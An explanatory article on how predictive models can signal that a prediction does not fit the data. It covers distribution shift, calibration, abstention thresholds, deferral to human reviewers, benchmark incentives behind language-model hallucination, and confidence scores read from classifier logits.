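# How predictive models can signal that a prediction does not fit the data

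## What a predictor learns, and how a case can fail to fit it

A predictive model, or predictor, is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an estimate of something unknown about it. A classifier picks one answer from a fixed list, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. A scientific predictor returns a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature or a hidden parameter of a physical system. A language model returns text. People now build most predictors with machine learning. They collect past cases with known outcomes, and a computer adjusts the function until its outputs match those outcomes.

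A trained predictor returns an output for almost any input in the right format, even when the pattern in the past cases does not apply to that input. Researchers in statistics and machine learning have developed ways for a predictor to lower its stated confidence, withhold an answer or set off an alarm when this happens. Which of these methods can work depends on why the case does not fit.

### What training fixes and what it leaves open

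Every training set comes from a population of cases, each an input with its outcome, called the *training distribution* and written P below. A *loss function* assigns a penalty to each prediction, such as the squared difference between the predicted and observed temperature. Training adjusts the function f to minimize its average penalty on the training set. This average serves as an estimate of R_P(f), the average penalty over all of P.

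The cases the predictor is used on have their own distribution, Q, and *distribution shift* means any difference between P and Q. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the average penalty in use as R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ, where Δ is the change in average penalty from P to Q. Classical learning theory limits the gap between the average penalty on the data and R_P(f), but it limits Δ only under an added assumption about how P and Q are related.

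A short proof in the same book shows why. It considers a region A of possible inputs that never occurs under P but sometimes occurs under Q, and two worlds whose correct answers agree everywhere outside A and are opposite inside it. Both worlds produce the same training data, so any training method returns the same function in both, and on A that function is wrong in at least one of them. With two possible answers, its error rates on A in the two worlds add to 100%. Collecting more data from P does not help, because none of it falls in A. The function's output on A depends on its architecture, its starting values and how it was optimised. That output may be sensible, since many real patterns continue beyond the data, but the loss does not guarantee this.

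A model's stated uncertainty can fail along with its answer. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, trained a neural network on simulations to infer the hidden mean behind a noisy ten-dimensional observation. This problem has an exact solution, in which the uncertainty about the mean is the same wherever the observation lies. The network did well near the centre of its simulated data, which was 0 in each dimension. When the observations centred on 2 or more in each dimension, its stated uncertainty fell to zero, so it was most certain where it had the least training data. The original loss did not constrain the network's outputs outside the simulated range. The researchers added a second term that does, by enforcing Bayes' rule on a few unlabelled observations from outside the simulations. The estimates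 then became accurate again, even several standard deviations away from all the training data.

A classifier's probabilities may also fail to show that an input belongs to none of its classes. A typical classifier computes a raw score for each class, then applies the softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The resulting probabilities always add up to one. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier receives a photograph of a truck and computes raw scores of 1 for cat and −2 for dog. The softmax turns these into 95% and 5%. Raw scores of −4 and −7 give the same probabilities, because the result depends only on the difference between the scores. Zhao describes softmax probabilities as relative scores among the known classes, which need not measure whether the input belongs to any of them.

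### Five ways a case can resist the learned pattern

Some cases are hard to predict even without any shift. A handwritten digit can lie halfway between a 1 and a 7, and the right output is then a probability near 50% for each. Such *inherent ambiguity* causes what statisticians call *aleatoric* uncertainty, which remains however much data of the same kind anyone collects. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that the distinction is a modelling convention that depends on the choice of model and inputs. For example, the digit may stop being ambiguous if the model also sees the rest of the postcode.

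*Input shift* means that the inputs change while the rule linking input to outcome stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. What counts as a pedestrian does not change in the dark, so a model that had learned the true rule for all light levels would lose no accuracy from the shift.

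Models often learn something other than the true rule. Zhao describes a toy world in which a core feature always determines the answer, while a second feature only tends to match it, as the background of a photograph tends to match the animal in front. Suppose the background matches in 95% of training cases but in 10% of cases in use. A model that relies on the background is right 95% of the time in training and 10% of the time in use, although the true rule never changed. If the background matches equally often in every batch of training data, you can't tell from those data that it is the unstable feature.

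In another example from Hodge and colleagues, a traffic-sign detector built for the European market encounters a Chinese sign. This is *new-class shift*, in which the right answer is not among those the model can give. Changing the probabilities it assigns to the European signs does not make any of them correct.

In a *changed relationship*, the same input leads to a different outcome. For example, when a city lowers its speed limits, the same trip at the same hour takes longer than a navigation app predicts. The inputs look the same as before, so someone has to compare predicted journey times with actual ones to find the problem. A changed relationship is easy to mistake for input shift. Hodge and colleagues list a mix-up of Celsius and Fahrenheit between two parts of a system as a cause of input shift. But if the model receives only the number, without the unit, a reading of 30 now corresponds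 to different weather, which is a changed relationship by their own definition.

Papers also use different names for these shifts. Input shift is usually called "covariate shift". *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for new classes, which the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls "Concept/Semantic-shift". Hodge and colleagues reserve "concept shift" for a changed relationship. Zhao uses "semantic shift" for a change in a nuisance factor that leaves the underlying task unchanged.

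The remaining kind is *an extreme beyond the range of the training data*, such as a heatwave that breaks every local record. The learned pattern may not continue that far, and weather researchers disagree about how well it does. Forecasting models that learn from decades of past weather now match or beat physics-based models on most overall scores. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and separated extremes inside the training range from records beyond it. The evidence on records was narrower, and it favoured the physics-based models. The learned models underestimated how often records are broken and by how much.

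Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that the first global assessment of such records tested models that return a single forecast. Training on squared error pushes a single forecast towards the average of the possible futures. If a day's high is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees, the best such forecast is 40. An assessment of only the days that reached 42 will then find the forecast two degrees too low, even if the model predicts averages perfectly, so this error is not evidence of a failure to extrapolate.

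They therefore compared the leading physics-based ensemble with four learned models that return a spread of possible outcomes, using records set over land in 2022 and counting false alarms as well as misses. The learned models did better on heat and cold at almost every lead time and record margin, but their advantage on wind shrank at larger record margins and longer lead times. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports a similar result for heat but does not rule out that the models extrapolate imperfectly.

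The newer results look like good evidence against the claim that learned models generally fail when conditions exceed the record, but weaker evidence about whether those models can extrapolate. Part of the learned models' advantage on heat came from the physics-based ensemble predicting temperatures far beyond the record too often. A local record is also not always new to a global model, since a temperature that breaks the April record in Belgium may be ordinary in southern Spain.

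### Three signals a system can give

A *graded confidence* is a number attached to each prediction, which leaves the decision to whoever uses it. It suits inherent ambiguity well, because 55% for "1" and 45% for "7" is a complete and useful answer. But it can also give false assurance. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that people may not question a wrong answer given at 95% confidence, whereas high stated uncertainty gives them the chance to step in.

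*Abstention* means withholding the answer on one case, by returning "I don't know" or passing the case to someone else. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, treats it as one more action available to the system. The designer can give it a fixed penalty or score it by how well the person or larger model that takes over performs. Abstention is the natural response to the Chinese traffic sign. Abstaining more often lowers coverage (the share of cases the system answers), with the aim of also lowering selective risk (the error rate among those answers).

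An *alarm* is a signal, drawn from a stream of cases, that the model as a whole no longer fits the data. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 answers an 80% probability of being right, and 600 turn out to be right. No single error is remarkable, because one answer in five should be wrong. But if the 80% were accurate and the errors independent, the number of right answers would stay within about 25 of 800 in most batches of that size, and 600 is about 16 standard deviations away. The navigation app's problem could be detected in the same way if someone recorded the journey times. An alarm is unlikely to catch a single unusual case, because one Chinese sign among thousands of ordinary ones barely changes any average over the stream. Hodge and colleagues pair the run-time monitor in a safety-critical system with an update strategy, which sets out in advance what the operators do after an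 alert.

### What makes a confidence number good

A *confidence score* is a number attached to a prediction, meant to be higher when the prediction is more trustworthy. It can be good in two separate ways.

A predictor is *calibrated* if, for every probability v it outputs, the outcome occurs in a fraction v of the cases that receive v. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the example of weather forecasts, where it should rain on 60% of the days that have a 60% forecast.

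*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The definition of a positive case depends on the task. For a confidence score, the positives can be the predictions that turned out right.

Take two predictors that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

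| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 70 right answers | 70% | 52% |
| Score on the 30 wrong answers | 70% | 51% |
| Share right at each score | 70% at 70% | 100% at 52%, 0% at 51% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Predictor A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every case the same percentage, which doesn't help find the 30 errors. Predictor B gives 52% to every right answer and 51% to every wrong one, so it separates them perfectly, although both percentages are far off. Anyone with a set of checked answers can fix B by replacing 52% with 100% and 51% with 0%. Relabelling can't fix A, because right and wrong answers would still have the same percentage.

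Simeone proves that any predictor that, like A, ignores its input and always returns the overall frequency is calibrated. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares two forecasts for a town where it rains on half the days. The first is always 50% and is calibrated. The second is almost always 0% or 100% and correct, but a few intermediate forecasts are off by two percentage points. The second forecast gives at least as good an expected payoff for any decision that depends on the weather.

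According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), all previously known measures of calibration error reward a predictor for giving the overall frequency as its forecast for every case, even when it could report true and more informative probabilities. One reason is sampling noise. When forecasts vary, few cases share each forecast value, so chance differences between the forecast and the observed frequency count as error. A constant forecast pools all the cases, which reduces this noise.

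Good ranking can also hide errors in a model's probabilities. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes a medical model that ranks patients correctly by risk but overstates every patient's risk. It cites a review in which 63% of models came with a measure of ranking and only 36% with a measure of calibration.

Both properties of a score depend on the population it is applied to. When a camera system gives images a score of 90%, it may be right on 90% of those taken in daytime but only half of those taken at night. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore treat calibration on familiar data as a weak predictor of behaviour under shift, and recommend testing on shifted data directly.

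## Deciding when a model should answer and when it should abstain

A confidence score only helps once someone has decided how high it must be for the model to answer. C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise characters, showed in papers from 1957 and 1970 that the best threshold follows from the penalty assigned to each outcome.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Suppose the penalty is 5 for a wrong answer, 1 for abstaining and 0 for a right answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty for giving it is 5 × (1 − p). This is lower than the penalty for abstaining when 5 × (1 − p) < 1, which means p > 0.8. For example, the average penalty for answering is 0.5 at p = 0.9 and 1.5 at p = 0.7.

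For other costs, the threshold t is

t = (cost of an error − cost of an abstention) / (cost of an error − cost of a right answer).

Multiplying all three costs by the same number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves t unchanged. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a paper on how benchmarks should treat abstention, Ravikumar (2026) points out that the costs therefore affect the decision only through t. For example, costs of 50, 10 and 0 lead to the same choices as 5, 1 and 0.

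The rule can also be written as a score. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) give 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, which is higher than the score for abstaining only when p is above t. With t = 0.8, a right answer earns 0.2 points and a wrong one loses 0.8, so one error cancels four right answers. Developers can also use such a score as a reward in training.

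All this assumes that p is the true probability of being right. The two predictors described earlier each got 70 of 100 questions right. With the penalties above, the total is 150 for answering everything and 100 for abstaining on everything. Predictor A gives every answer 70%, and Predictor B gives 52% to right answers and 51% to wrong ones, so both abstain throughout and have a penalty of 100. A can't do better because it gives every answer the same score. But if someone relabels B's scores as 100% and 0%, B answers exactly the 70 questions it gets right, and its penalty falls to 30. This is possible because B already ranked right answers above wrong ones, and calibrating its scores put the threshold between the two groups.

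The rule also can't correct a probability that is badly wrong. When the cat-or-dog classifier gives a truck a 95% probability of being a cat, the probability exceeds the 0.8 threshold, so the model answers even though both possible answers are wrong.

### Coverage, selective risk and the curve that joins them

Say a model receives 1,000 cases, answers 800 and gets 40 of those wrong. Its coverage is 800/1,000, or 80%, and its selective risk is 40/800, or 5%. Its wrong answers make up 4% of all cases, a figure that is easy to confuse with selective risk but can change independently of it. If the model also abstained on a random half of the 800, it would give about 20 wrong answers, or 2% of all cases. Its selective risk would still be about 5%, so anyone relying on an answer would be no safer than before.

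With a penalty of 5 per error and 1 per abstention, the 40 errors and 200 abstentions add up to 40 × 5 + 200 × 1 = 400. Whether abstaining was worth it depends on how many of the 200 withheld answers would have been wrong. If 100 would have been wrong, answering everything would have led to a penalty of 140 × 5 = 700. If only 20 would have been wrong, the penalty would have been 60 × 5 = 300, and the model abstained too much. So it's worth checking a sample of withheld answers as well as released ones.

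A low selective risk doesn't prove that the model followed the rule either, because the threshold applies to each case and selective risk is an average. All 40 errors could come from 100 cases in which the model had only a 60% chance of being right. Abstaining on those cases would have reduced the loss on them from 200 to 100.

Averages can hide differences between groups of users too. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that abstains more often on medical questions in Swahili than in widely used languages. That is appropriate if the model is less competent in Swahili, but undesirable if it abstains more often on questions of equal difficulty. Ravikumar recommends reporting the abstention rate and the accuracy of the answers given for each group.

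The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold, with coverage on the horizontal axis. To draw it, one ranks the cases from highest to lowest confidence and adds them one at a time, recomputing the error rate after each. At the right-hand end the model answers every case, so the selective risk equals its ordinary error rate, which is 14% in the example with 140 potential errors. The threshold chosen in that example corresponds to the point at 80% coverage and 5% risk.

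If the score is unrelated to correctness, the curve is roughly flat at 14%, because answers at every score level have about the same error rate. A perfect score ranks all 860 right answers first, so the curve stays at zero up to 86% coverage and then climbs to 14%. Most real curves lie between these two. The left-hand end is usually jagged because it rests on few cases, but a persistent bump there means that some of the model's most confident answers are wrong, and raising the threshold won't remove them.

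The shape of the curve depends only on how the score ranks the cases, and the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions determine which point on it to choose. If the penalty is 5 for a wrong answer, 1 for abstaining and 0 for a correct answer, the model should answer more cases as long as fewer than one in five of the added answers are wrong. Researchers also use single numbers to summarize the whole curve.

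A curve measured on one population may not hold for another. Terven and colleagues built filters that decide whether to show a language model's answer. They calibrated the filters on one set of trivia questions and applied them unchanged to a different set of factual questions, where even the best filter scored worse than never answering.

### What happens after an abstention

The drawbacks of abstaining depend on who or what handles the case next. A safe default, such as a car slowing to a stop, needs no other model or person, but it causes delay and may be dangerous on a motorway. A larger model takes more computing time and may make the same mistake if it learned from the same data. Human review takes staff time, and reviewers also get some cases wrong.

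The rule should account for the reviewer's errors. The reviewer's time counts as a loss of 0.5 per case, and a wrong decision counts as a loss of 5 whether the model or the reviewer makes it. If the reviewer's error rate is h, handing over a case has an expected loss of 0.5 + 5h. This is 1, the figure used so far, if the reviewer errs on 10% of the cases. If they err on 30%, it is 2, and the threshold for answering falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

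In the example, the reviewer receives 200 cases. At a 10% error rate, the reviewer gets 20 wrong, so 60 of the 1,000 final decisions are wrong, including the 40 errors in the answers the model released. At 30%, the total rises to 100, still fewer than the 140 errors if the model answered everything. Once the reviewer's error rate reaches 40%, handing cases over saves no money.

The reviewer's average error rate is too crude for individual cases, because cases that are hard for the model may or may not be hard for a person. Suppose the model has a 75% chance of being right on each of two images, which gives its answer an expected loss of 1.25. The first image is a smudged digit that the reviewer misreads 40% of the time, and handing it over has an expected loss of 2.5. The second is a road sign at night that the reviewer misreads 2% of the time, and handing it over has an expected loss of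 0.6. The model should answer for the digit and hand over the sign, although it is equally confident about both.

*Learning to defer* means training the hand-over rule on the reviewer's past decisions as well as the true outcomes, so it can compare the model's and the reviewer's error rates for each case. This requires a record of cases the reviewer has judged. The estimates go out of date if a different reviewer takes over or the same one gets more cases than they have time for.

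### The argument that grading rewards guessing

Language models often answer with little basis, and researchers call the resulting plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem persists because of how developers grade the models. A model first learns to imitate text. If the text mentions an obscure person's birthday only once, the model has no pattern to learn it from, and its imitation will include made-up dates. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In Chow's terms, an error is then penalized no more than an abstention, so the threshold is zero and any chance of being right justifies a guess.

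One review of ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6, while "I don't know" could score only 3 or 4. Ten hand-picked benchmarks are a small sample, but several of them regularly appear in developers' announcements of new models.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows below are calculated from its figures.

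| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Selective risk | 54% | 76% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini does slightly better than the newer model, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The comparison supports the argument about grading, but it doesn't show that the newer model is good at deciding when to answer. More than half of the newer model's answers were wrong, so at a threshold of 0.5 it would have scored higher by never answering.

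Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison with GPT-5-mini as the cautious model in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later, peer-reviewed version of the paper. GPT-5-mini again had the lower accuracy, 16.0% against 20.6%. They then added an instruction saying that only right answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for the other model.

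The rerun also gives rough evidence that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Without the instruction, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. With the instruction, it answered another 62% of the questions, but this added only about 6 percentage points of right answers, so fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the questions of existing benchmarks, which they call an *open rubric*. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for an error means that a model should answer only when its confidence is above t. For t = 0.8, the penalty is 4 points. They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple remedy for hallucination in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.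 The remedy lowered every model's accuracy, and GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%. When each error lost 1 point, the remedy raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question.

When the rule was stated in the question, the remedy helped at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the researchers changed the remedy for that case, so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

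### How well the argument holds up

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for not abstaining, but don't separate them in an experiment.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. In their view, a language model only continues patterns of text and has no internal representation of what it knows, so no reward can teach it when to abstain. They tested an outside checker that compares claims with a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. But this evidence comes from their own system, and a checker's success doesn't show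 that incentives fail. GPT-5-mini's abstentions also count against the claim that a model has no representation of what it knows, since without a usable signal, the answers it withheld would not have been mostly wrong.

An incentive to abstain can't supply a missing signal of when to abstain. When Kalai and colleagues stated in the question that each error would lose 3 or 9 points, all four models without the remedy still answered too often and scored below zero.

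Ravikumar considers a different objection, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already improved abstention through further training, without any change to the benchmarks. GPT-5-mini looks like an example, since OpenAI released it even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy. Ravikumar replies that training for reasoning can undo such gains, and cites a test in which such training worsened abstention by 24% on average, though across only two pairs of models. Grading seems to push developers towards guessing, but not so strongly that they can't resist.

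When a benchmark penalizes wrong answers, a system that never answers can rank first. This happened when Ravikumar rescored the published SimpleQA results of eight older models at a threshold of 0.5, because even the best of them was right on only 47% of the questions it tried. Ravikumar's solution is to publish the ranking at a range of thresholds, so that readers can see how heavily errors must be penalized before each model stops being useful. At thresholds below 0.38, four of the eight models outscore a system that never answers.

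Some scoreboards already penalise errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built AA-Omniscience, a 6,000-question benchmark scored from −100 to 100, in which each wrong answer cancels a right one. Ravikumar reports that only three of the first 36 models scored above zero. GPT-6 Astra leads the current leaderboard (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*) with 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 43. Fable 5.1 gets 67% of the questions right, so it must get about 24% wrong and abstain on at most 9%. It therefore answers wrongly more than twice as often as it abstains, even though it scores near the top of a benchmark that penalises errors.

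Outside a test, people rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The model or its developer then has to estimate from the question how much harm an error could do. Inventing a meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, but someone could be injured if the model makes up the capacity limit of a lift.

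## Reading confidence from a trained classifier

The rule for when to answer depends on the probability that the answer is right. Getting this probability from the classifier itself takes the least extra computation, because its last layer already computes the raw scores, called *logits*, that the softmax turns into probabilities.

### From logits to a score

Suppose a classifier receives a photograph and computes logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The *maximum softmax probability* (MSP) is the largest of the three, 84.4%.

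The *margin* is the difference between the two highest probabilities, here 0.73. The *entropy* is the sum of each probability multiplied by its negative logarithm, here 0.52. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable (1.10 for three classes), so a lower value means more confidence.

MSP, margin and entropy always rank cases in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are more. For example, a prediction with probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1% has the same MSP (0.5) as one with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. The first is less certain by margin (0.01 against 0.25), while the second is less certain by entropy (1.04 against 0.74).

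The *energy score* is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, here ln 64.7 = 4.17. (Papers usually define energy as the negative of this number.) Unlike the softmax probabilities, it depends on the overall size of the logits. In the truck example, logits of 1 and −2 give an energy score of 1.05, while logits of −4 and −7 give −3.95. This is why researchers mostly use energy to detect unfamiliar inputs.

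Energy is less suited to finding wrong answers, a task at which few scores consistently beat MSP. If the logits for cat and dog are 10 and 9.9, the top class gets only 52%, but the energy score is 10.6, far above the 4.17 of the clearer photograph. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, compared four scores on four sets of video clips. Either MSP or entropy had the lowest area under the risk-coverage curve on each set. On the set with the largest gap, MSP had an AUROC of 0.87 for separating right from wrong answers and energy had 0.80, but on another set all four scores were within half a point of each other. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report a similar gap on shifted images for ViT-B/16, a widely used image classifier, with 0.85 for MSP and 0.77 for energy.

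### Adjusting the probabilities on held-out data

An MSP of 0.84 doesn't guarantee that the model is right 84% of the time. Gillis and Trappenberg list *temperature scaling* as the baseline for calibrating a network after training. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. At T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the MSP falls from 0.84 to 0.63. A temperature below 1 raises the MSP.

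To choose T, one needs labelled cases that the model did not train on, since its probabilities on the training cases are often too high. For each candidate T, one averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class over these cases, then picks the T with the lowest average. A 95% answer adds 0.05 to the total if it is right but 3.0 if it is wrong, so confident errors lead to a higher T.

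For example, the cat-or-dog classifier gives 95% whenever its two logits differ by 3. Suppose it is right on only 80% of the held-out cases with that difference. The average penalty on those cases is lowest when the classifier gives the top class 80%, which requires a difference of 1.39. The best temperature T is therefore 3/1.39, or about 2.2. Real held-out cases have many different logit differences, and the same T applies to all of them, so confidence matches accuracy only approximately.

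*Platt scaling*, also called logistic calibration, fits two numbers, a and b, instead of one. It estimates the probability that an answer with score s is right as 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)), choosing a and b to minimize the same kind of penalty on held-out answers marked right or wrong. With a = 4 and b = −1, a margin of 0.73 becomes 87% and a margin of 0.1 becomes 35%. Platt scaling also works for scores that aren't probabilities, such as energy.

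Neither method changes which class ranks highest, so accuracy stays the same. Platt scaling also preserves the ranking of cases as long as a is positive, because a higher score always becomes a higher probability. The AUROC and the risk-coverage curve therefore don't change. However, a threshold such as 0.8, chosen by weighing the consequences of each decision, now works roughly as intended.

Temperature scaling can change the ranking when there are more than two classes. Compare the first photograph with one whose logits are 4, 2.4 and −4. At T = 1, the first photograph has the higher MSP, at 0.84 against 0.83. At T = 2, the second has the higher MSP, at 0.68 against 0.63, because the higher temperature raises the probability of the first photograph's third class, while that of the second photograph's third class stays negligible. The temperature is fitted to make the probabilities accurate,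 not to improve the ranking, so the ranking may get better or worse.

As with Predictor A, recalibration can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones with the same logits, and the fit holds only for cases like the held-out ones.

### Confidence on strange inputs

A proof that a classifier's confidence rises towards 100% on inputs far from the training data seems to contradict a finding that it usually falls on such inputs.

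Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides its input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. An input multiplied by an ever larger factor eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the top two grows without limit unless their rates are equal.

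Suppose the two logits in that last region are 0.3α + 1 and 0.1α + 2. Their difference is 0.2α − 1, so the top class has a probability of 73% at α = 10 and 99.99% at α = 50. Temperature scaling only means that α must be larger to reach the same confidence. With T = 2, the probability reaches 99.99% at α = 95.

The proof covers almost any starting input, but it requires inputs that can grow without limit. A sensor reading may have no upper limit, but pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so Hein and colleagues also tested images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they multiplied random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1, which takes most pixels out of range. They then cut the values back to the valid range, and the network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the resulting images.

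*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite tendency in networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs moved towards the best constant guess, which is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the model used it for every input. For a classifier, this guess is the share of each class in the training data, or 10% each for ten equally common classes. The pattern appeared across eight datasets with shifts such as blurred faces, sketches of familiar objects and reviews by new customers.

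Their explanation starts with *features*, the intermediate values that each layer passes to the next. Training adapts each layer's weights to the patterns of features that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input tends to produce features that match these patterns poorly, so multiplying them by the weights gives smaller numbers. This signal shrinks further at each later layer, so the output comes mostly from the biases, constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When the researchers removed the signal entirely at a late layer, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant guess.

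Both groups tested ReLU networks on images, so the type of network doesn't explain why their results differ. Scaling up an input makes its features larger, while blurring a photograph or replacing it with a sketch tends to weaken the patterns that later layers respond to. The proof by Hein and colleagues is therefore more relevant to inputs without a natural limit, such as readings from a faulty pressure sensor that returns 10,000 instead of 10. The network is more likely to drift towards a constant guess when a photograph is foggy or blurred.

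The drift is only a tendency, and Kang and colleagues say they can't yet predict when it will occur. It didn't occur for images deliberately altered to fool the network, or for a network that estimated people's ages from photographs with specks of random noise. That network's estimates rose with the noise, possibly because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles.

Even when confidence falls on unfamiliar data, it may not fall far enough to flag the prediction. The CIFAR-10 network tested by Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, still far above the 10% it would have if it gave all ten classes equal probability. A rule that accepts predictions with at least 80% confidence would still accept many of those for the house numbers.

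A classifier can still be overconfident when its predictions on unfamiliar inputs drift towards the class shares in its training data. If 95% of the scans in a medical training set are healthy, the probability it assigns to an unfamiliar scan being healthy drifts towards 95%.

Kang and colleagues suggest choosing what the model predicts so that its constant guess is cautious. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. By the earlier formula, these rewards imply a threshold of 0.8. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network whose predictions drift towards these averages abstains. On four image datasets, the network abstained more often as the shift grew and earned more reward than an ordinary classifier. But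 that classifier had no threshold and almost never abstained, so the comparison doesn't show that predicting rewards works better than MSP with a threshold of 0.8.

Hein and colleagues instead added noise images to the training data and penalized confident answers on them, including on versions altered slightly to raise the confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, this reduced average confidence from 82% to 10% on noise and from 80% to 26% on house numbers, without raising the error rate on ordinary test images. But average confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other kinds of object. The method seems to help most when the input looks very different from the training images. The proof also still applies, since scaling up the noise by a median factor of 45 produced 99.9% confidence.

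Hein and colleagues concluded that only a different architecture could remove the problem. They proved that one older design, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples, gives almost equal probabilities far from the data. Gillis and Trappenberg also list a 2020 method that corrects the overconfidence of ReLU networks by treating the last layer's weights as uncertain.

### Adding information from the features

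MSP reduces everything the network has computed about an image to one number. Shin and Kim tested whether the features just before the logits contain further evidence of an error. ViT-B/16 computes 768 of these features for each image, so each image corresponds to a point in 768-dimensional space.

At any such point, MSP rises fastest in one direction. A small step in any of the 767 directions at right angles to it barely changes MSP, so two images can have the same MSP but quite different features. The direction of fastest increase varies from point to point, so a larger step at right angles to it may change MSP noticeably.

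The same is true of any smooth score that is a single number, including the one Shin and Kim propose. The figure of 767 shows that there could be more information, but only experiments can show whether any of it helps find errors.

Their method, CANARY, needs no further training of the classifier. It has four steps.

1. Collect the features of all training images that the classifier got right. Use principal component analysis to find the 512 directions in which they vary most, and remove those directions. For ViT-B/16, this leaves a *residual* of 256 dimensions. The removed directions mostly separate one class from another, which MSP already reflects.
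2. For a new image, take the class that the classifier predicts, such as goldfish. Measure the distance from the image's residual to its 100th-nearest neighbour among the correctly classified training images of goldfish. A large distance means that the image is unusual for a goldfish.
3. Convert the distance into the share of correctly classified held-out images that have a larger one. Convert MSP in the same way, into the share that have an equal or lower MSP. Both numbers now run from 0 to 1, with low values as a warning.
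4. Combine them as w × ln(MSP share) + (1 − w) × ln(distance share). The weight w is the value that best separates right from wrong answers on ordinary held-out images.

The weight determines how much an unusual residual matters. For ViT-B/16, the weight was 0.95, so a drop in an image's distance share from 0.5 to 0.01 lowers its score as much as a drop in its MSP share from 0.60 to 0.49. For EfficientNet-B4, another image classifier, the weight was 0.70, so the same drop in distance share lowers the score as much as a drop in MSP share from 0.60 to 0.11.

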